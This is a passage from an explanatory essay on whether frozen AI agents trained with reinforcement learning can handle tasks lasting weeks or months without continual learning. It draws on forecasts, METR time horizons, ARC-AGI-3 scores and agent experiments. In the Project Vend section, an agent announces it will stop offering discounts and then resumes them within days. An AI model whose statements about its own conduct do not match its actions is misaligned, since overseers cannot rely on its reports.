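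Epoch AI notes that context windows this long will also need better hardware and algorithms, or they will be very slow or expensive, and that longer RL runs slow down research. Amodei says that models are already very good at learning within a million tokens and that the only obstacle to longer windows is the difficulty of running them. Patel's objection would apply even if a huge window were cheap. People compress what they learn, and he thinks the compression helps them generalise, whereas a context window just grows.

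Putting the lessons into the weights can make a model expensive to run, as Patel explains in his August 2026 essay. A model like DeepSeek-V3 runs efficiently only when it processes more than about 2,400 streams of text at once with the same weights. He roughly estimates that one person with a private copy of the weights could get less than a hundredth of that efficiency. A large company could share one copy among many agents, but a small firm with one invoice agent couldn't. The estimate assumes that learning changes all the weights, so small add-ons like those in the LoRA experiments would reduce the cost.

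### Replies that question the comparison with people

In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Nathan Lambert objects to Patel's standard. He argues that AI companies have stopped trying to copy human intelligence and are instead improving the language models they already have as fast as they can. In his view, these models reason, though not as people do, and he expects systems built on them to learn continually in their own way too. He points to memory features and how quickly models pick up hints from context. He predicted that this would "start to appear magical" with the more powerful models of the following 18 months.

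Lambert's standard makes sense for an employer, who cares little whether the agent learns like a clerk as long as the books are right. But the agent still has to obtain and keep the company's private facts. Lambert expects context and memory to be enough for this, so he seems to disagree with Patel mainly about whether it requires a new method.

Greenblatt accepts more of Patel's argument. He agrees that learning on the job is very useful, and his median date for AI causing drastic change, around 2032, is not far from Patel's. He disagrees that RL must be unlike human learning. People at work notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which he thinks resembles an RL update. Current models are worse at this because they can't judge their own work reliably enough for training to optimise against that judgement, and because they learn less from each update. Greenblatt thinks both are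 differences of degree and are shrinking.

This supports RL as a method of learning after release, but it doesn't show that RL before release is enough, because an agent that kept updating itself on its own work would be a continual learner. Greenblatt's more useful claim on that question is that, for most valuable tasks, models are limited by something other than a lack of on-the-job learning. When he wrote in 2025, agents couldn't match people who had three hours for a software task, and he thought this was usually because the models were confused or poor at acting as agents.

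He also expects AI research to become fully automated before models learn as efficiently as the best people. A human lifetime of learning takes perhaps 3 × 10²³ calculations, and training runs will soon use 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. With that much computation, a model that learned as efficiently as a person would already be far beyond any human, so he infers that progress will come from cruder methods. He expects developers to build many environments, use a lot of computation wherever feedback is scarce, and teach a skill once for every copy to use.

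Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, goes further. Mowshowitz quotes him as putting a 50% chance on flexible learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. Kokotajlo's reason is that AI systems that program and do research would speed up the search for it. Patel compares such plans to a shop that loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume. He finds it very implausible that AI researchers without a child's basic ability to learn will discover how to give machines that ability. He may be dismissing the idea too quickly. An AI system could find a better learning algorithm by testing thousands of candidates in short experiments, which is the kind of work RL suits. It would have more trouble finding an algorithm whose benefits appear only after months of use.

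### The forecasts so far

Several people in this dispute have made predictions with dates. The table includes Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two Anthropic researchers whom Patel interviewed in 2025.

| Forecast | State of things in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Douglas and Bricken, 2025: by the end of 2026 an agent can do a person's taxes, from collecting receipts to filing the form | Patel still found computer use slow in June 2026, and no public test appears to show the whole job |
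| Amodei, August 2025: continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems" | No company has shown a general solution |
| Douglas: continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026 | Better memory products and small experiments with weights |
| Patel, December 2025: laboratories will probably release something they call continual learning in 2026, but the human level may take another 5 to 10 years | Products have moved in this direction, and the longer forecast isn't due |
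| Amodei, early 2026: models do software engineering from start to finish within one or two years | Not yet due |
| Patel, June 2025: even odds on the taxes of a small business by 2028 and on human-like learning in office jobs by 2032 | Not yet due, though Mowshowitz would bet on both arriving sooner |

One of the memory products is Dreaming, a ChatGPT update that OpenAI released in June 2026. It works in the background to combine what ChatGPT has stored about a user and keep it current. The newsletter Turing Post points out that this memory belongs to the system around the model and doesn't show that the weights learn. *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*, a June 2026 paper that the newsletter also mentions, found that repeated rounds of training on an agent's experience can make the agent collapse when the experience is absorbed badly.

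The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports on a November paper by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors, in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, without a training procedure. It had access to graded answers to practice problems and could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit. Of the eight sessions reported for the main procedure, three ended with an edit and five with a withdrawal. The best edit raised accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started from the original weights, so gains did not accumulate across sessions, as they would need to in a continual learner. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves.

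Douglas's forecast therefore looks too optimistic by Patel's standard. But "satisfying" is vague, and someone content with good notes might say the forecast came true.

Amodei's forecasts about programming have been more accurate. In the interview he said his earlier forecast that AI would write 90% of the lines of code within three to six months had come true at Anthropic. The company's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a somewhat lower figure, over 80% of merged code in May 2026, perhaps because the counting method differs. Amodei calls the share of lines a very weak criterion. An agent could write every line of a program while a person decided each day what it should do next.

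### How far frozen models have come

The best-known measure of how well AI models handle long tasks is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A May 2026 update gives at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, about 270 times GPT-4's figure. The January figures predate a correction that lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR doesn't appear to have published a horizon for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model.

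These models' weights did not change during the tests, so the rise is strong evidence against the view that frozen weights would limit agents to short tasks.

A 50% horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean that an agent can be trusted with two days of work. Suppose the chance of a fatal error is the same in every hour. The chance of completing a task that takes a person $t$ hours is then

$$P(t) = 0.5^{\,t/16}$$

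This gives an 80% chance of success on a task of about five hours, 18% on a 40-hour week and 0.1% on a 160-hour month. The horizon would have to double six more times to give an even chance at six months of full-time work, or about 1,040 hours. *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time at roughly four months, so on that trend six doublings would take about two years. People who think RL is enough can point to this calculation, but it assumes that a six-month task differs from a 16-hour task only in length, which Patel denies.

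METR's tasks can't settle that, because they leave out most of what he considers important. They are largely software tasks that a program can score. Each starts from a clean state and contains what the agent needs to know. An agent never has to deal with the effects of its own work from last month, learn what a particular manager likes or notice that the rules have changed. In METR's 2025 paper on the method, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. Skilled people were thus much slower without experience of that particular code, and an agent with frozen weights and no notes never gains such experience.

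Agents did less well in OpenAI's measurements of real work than a 16-hour horizon suggests. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

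ARC-AGI-3 tests learning more directly. Its small interactive games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, it reported a best score of 0.5% among the leading models. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

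The model was the same in both runs, so the 37-point difference comes from the software. With a better way to handle its own history, the frozen model could apparently learn some games that the lower score alone would suggest it couldn't. This supports the view, shared by Mowshowitz and *Prosaic Continual Learning*, that better memory can do a lot for an unchanged model. The support is limited because the games are short and self-contained, and remembering what happened 200 moves ago is much easier than knowing in July which of January's lessons still hold. The ARC Prize Foundation also uses 62.7% for comparisons with other models, because those models ran with the same standard software.

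Research projects are closer to the work that Patel has in mind. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and co-authors gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar result. This is a small sample, but it suggests that an agent can carry out every technical step of a long project and still not produce research that specialists accept.

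In *Project Vend* (June 2025), Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent could search the web, email suppliers, set prices and keep notes. It lost money, partly by selling goods below cost and handing out discounts. When an employee asked why it offered a staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff, it announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, and mostly avoided losses. The model in the first phase is now old, and nobody can tell how much each change contributed to the improvement.

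### Why a failure is hard to attribute

The discounts may have returned because the agent can't learn from experience, but there are other possible causes. The agent may have saved no note about its decision, saved one but failed to read it, or read it and still given in to the next customer who asked nicely. Only some of these are failures to learn, and more RL might fix the others.

Suppose that in week seven the invoice agent books a paper invoice to the old code, 4100, although the bookkeeper corrected the agent the week before.

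| Possible cause | What would put it right |
|---|---|
| The agent kept nothing from the correction | Placing the correction in its context window |
| It needs many examples before it changes its behaviour (poor sample efficiency) | Several more corrections of the same kind |
| It has both codes in its notes and trusts the wrong one (poor judgement) | The same notes with a more capable model |
| It usually uses the new code but sometimes slips (weak reliability) | Running the same invoice several times and taking the most common answer |

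These tests are easy to run for an account code, but they can't be run for a company that failed after a year, because nobody can repeat the year with one note added.

The causes also overlap. An agent that keeps making occasional mistakes for six months has also failed to learn to double-check its work, as a clerk would. An explicit instruction can hide poor judgement, because a model that would choose the wrong note on its own may still follow an instruction about which one to use. Gain metrics measure how much an agent's current memory contributes, but not how much a better way of learning would have added.

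The case of Patel's podcast tools is ambiguous in the same way. He blames the lack of continual learning, Greenblatt thinks learning may well be the limiting factor in that case but not in most, and Mowshowitz suspects that Patel hasn't put enough work into the tools. Somebody could test this by giving one copy of a model a hundred of Patel's past edits, fine-tuning another copy on them, and having him rate both blind. If both improved greatly, the model had lacked only information. If neither did, continual learning by these methods wouldn't have helped.

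Successes are no easier to interpret, because whether a frozen agent with good notes has managed without continual learning depends on the definition.

### Hours, weeks and months

RL before release, on top of pretraining and SFT, is often enough for tasks that take a skilled person hours. METR's results show this for software tasks with clear goals, and ARC-AGI-3 shows that a frozen model can also work out unfamiliar rules within a session. In such cases the agent learns only from its context window and doesn't need to retain anything after the task. The remaining problem is mostly reliability, which more RL can plausibly improve.

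On tasks that last weeks, an agent that relied on RL and a single context window would usually run out of room. It would need compaction or notes, and RL can help teach it to use them well. With those, current methods can probably handle weeks of well-defined work with frequent checks, though the public evidence is still indirect. Open-ended work looks harder, judging by the rejected research papers. Those failures might come from poor judgement, so they don't show that changing weights would help.

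No public result shows whether RL before release can be enough for jobs lasting months. The answer probably depends on what the agent has to learn. If it mostly has to learn facts and rules that somebody can write down, as in most of the invoice work, a frozen model may do well for the whole six months, but only with well-kept notes. Patel's argument is most plausible for jobs that depend on judgement people acquire through long practice and can't easily put into words. Building a company and running a campaign are jobs of this kind, and developers have the fewest simulators and the slowest feedback for them.
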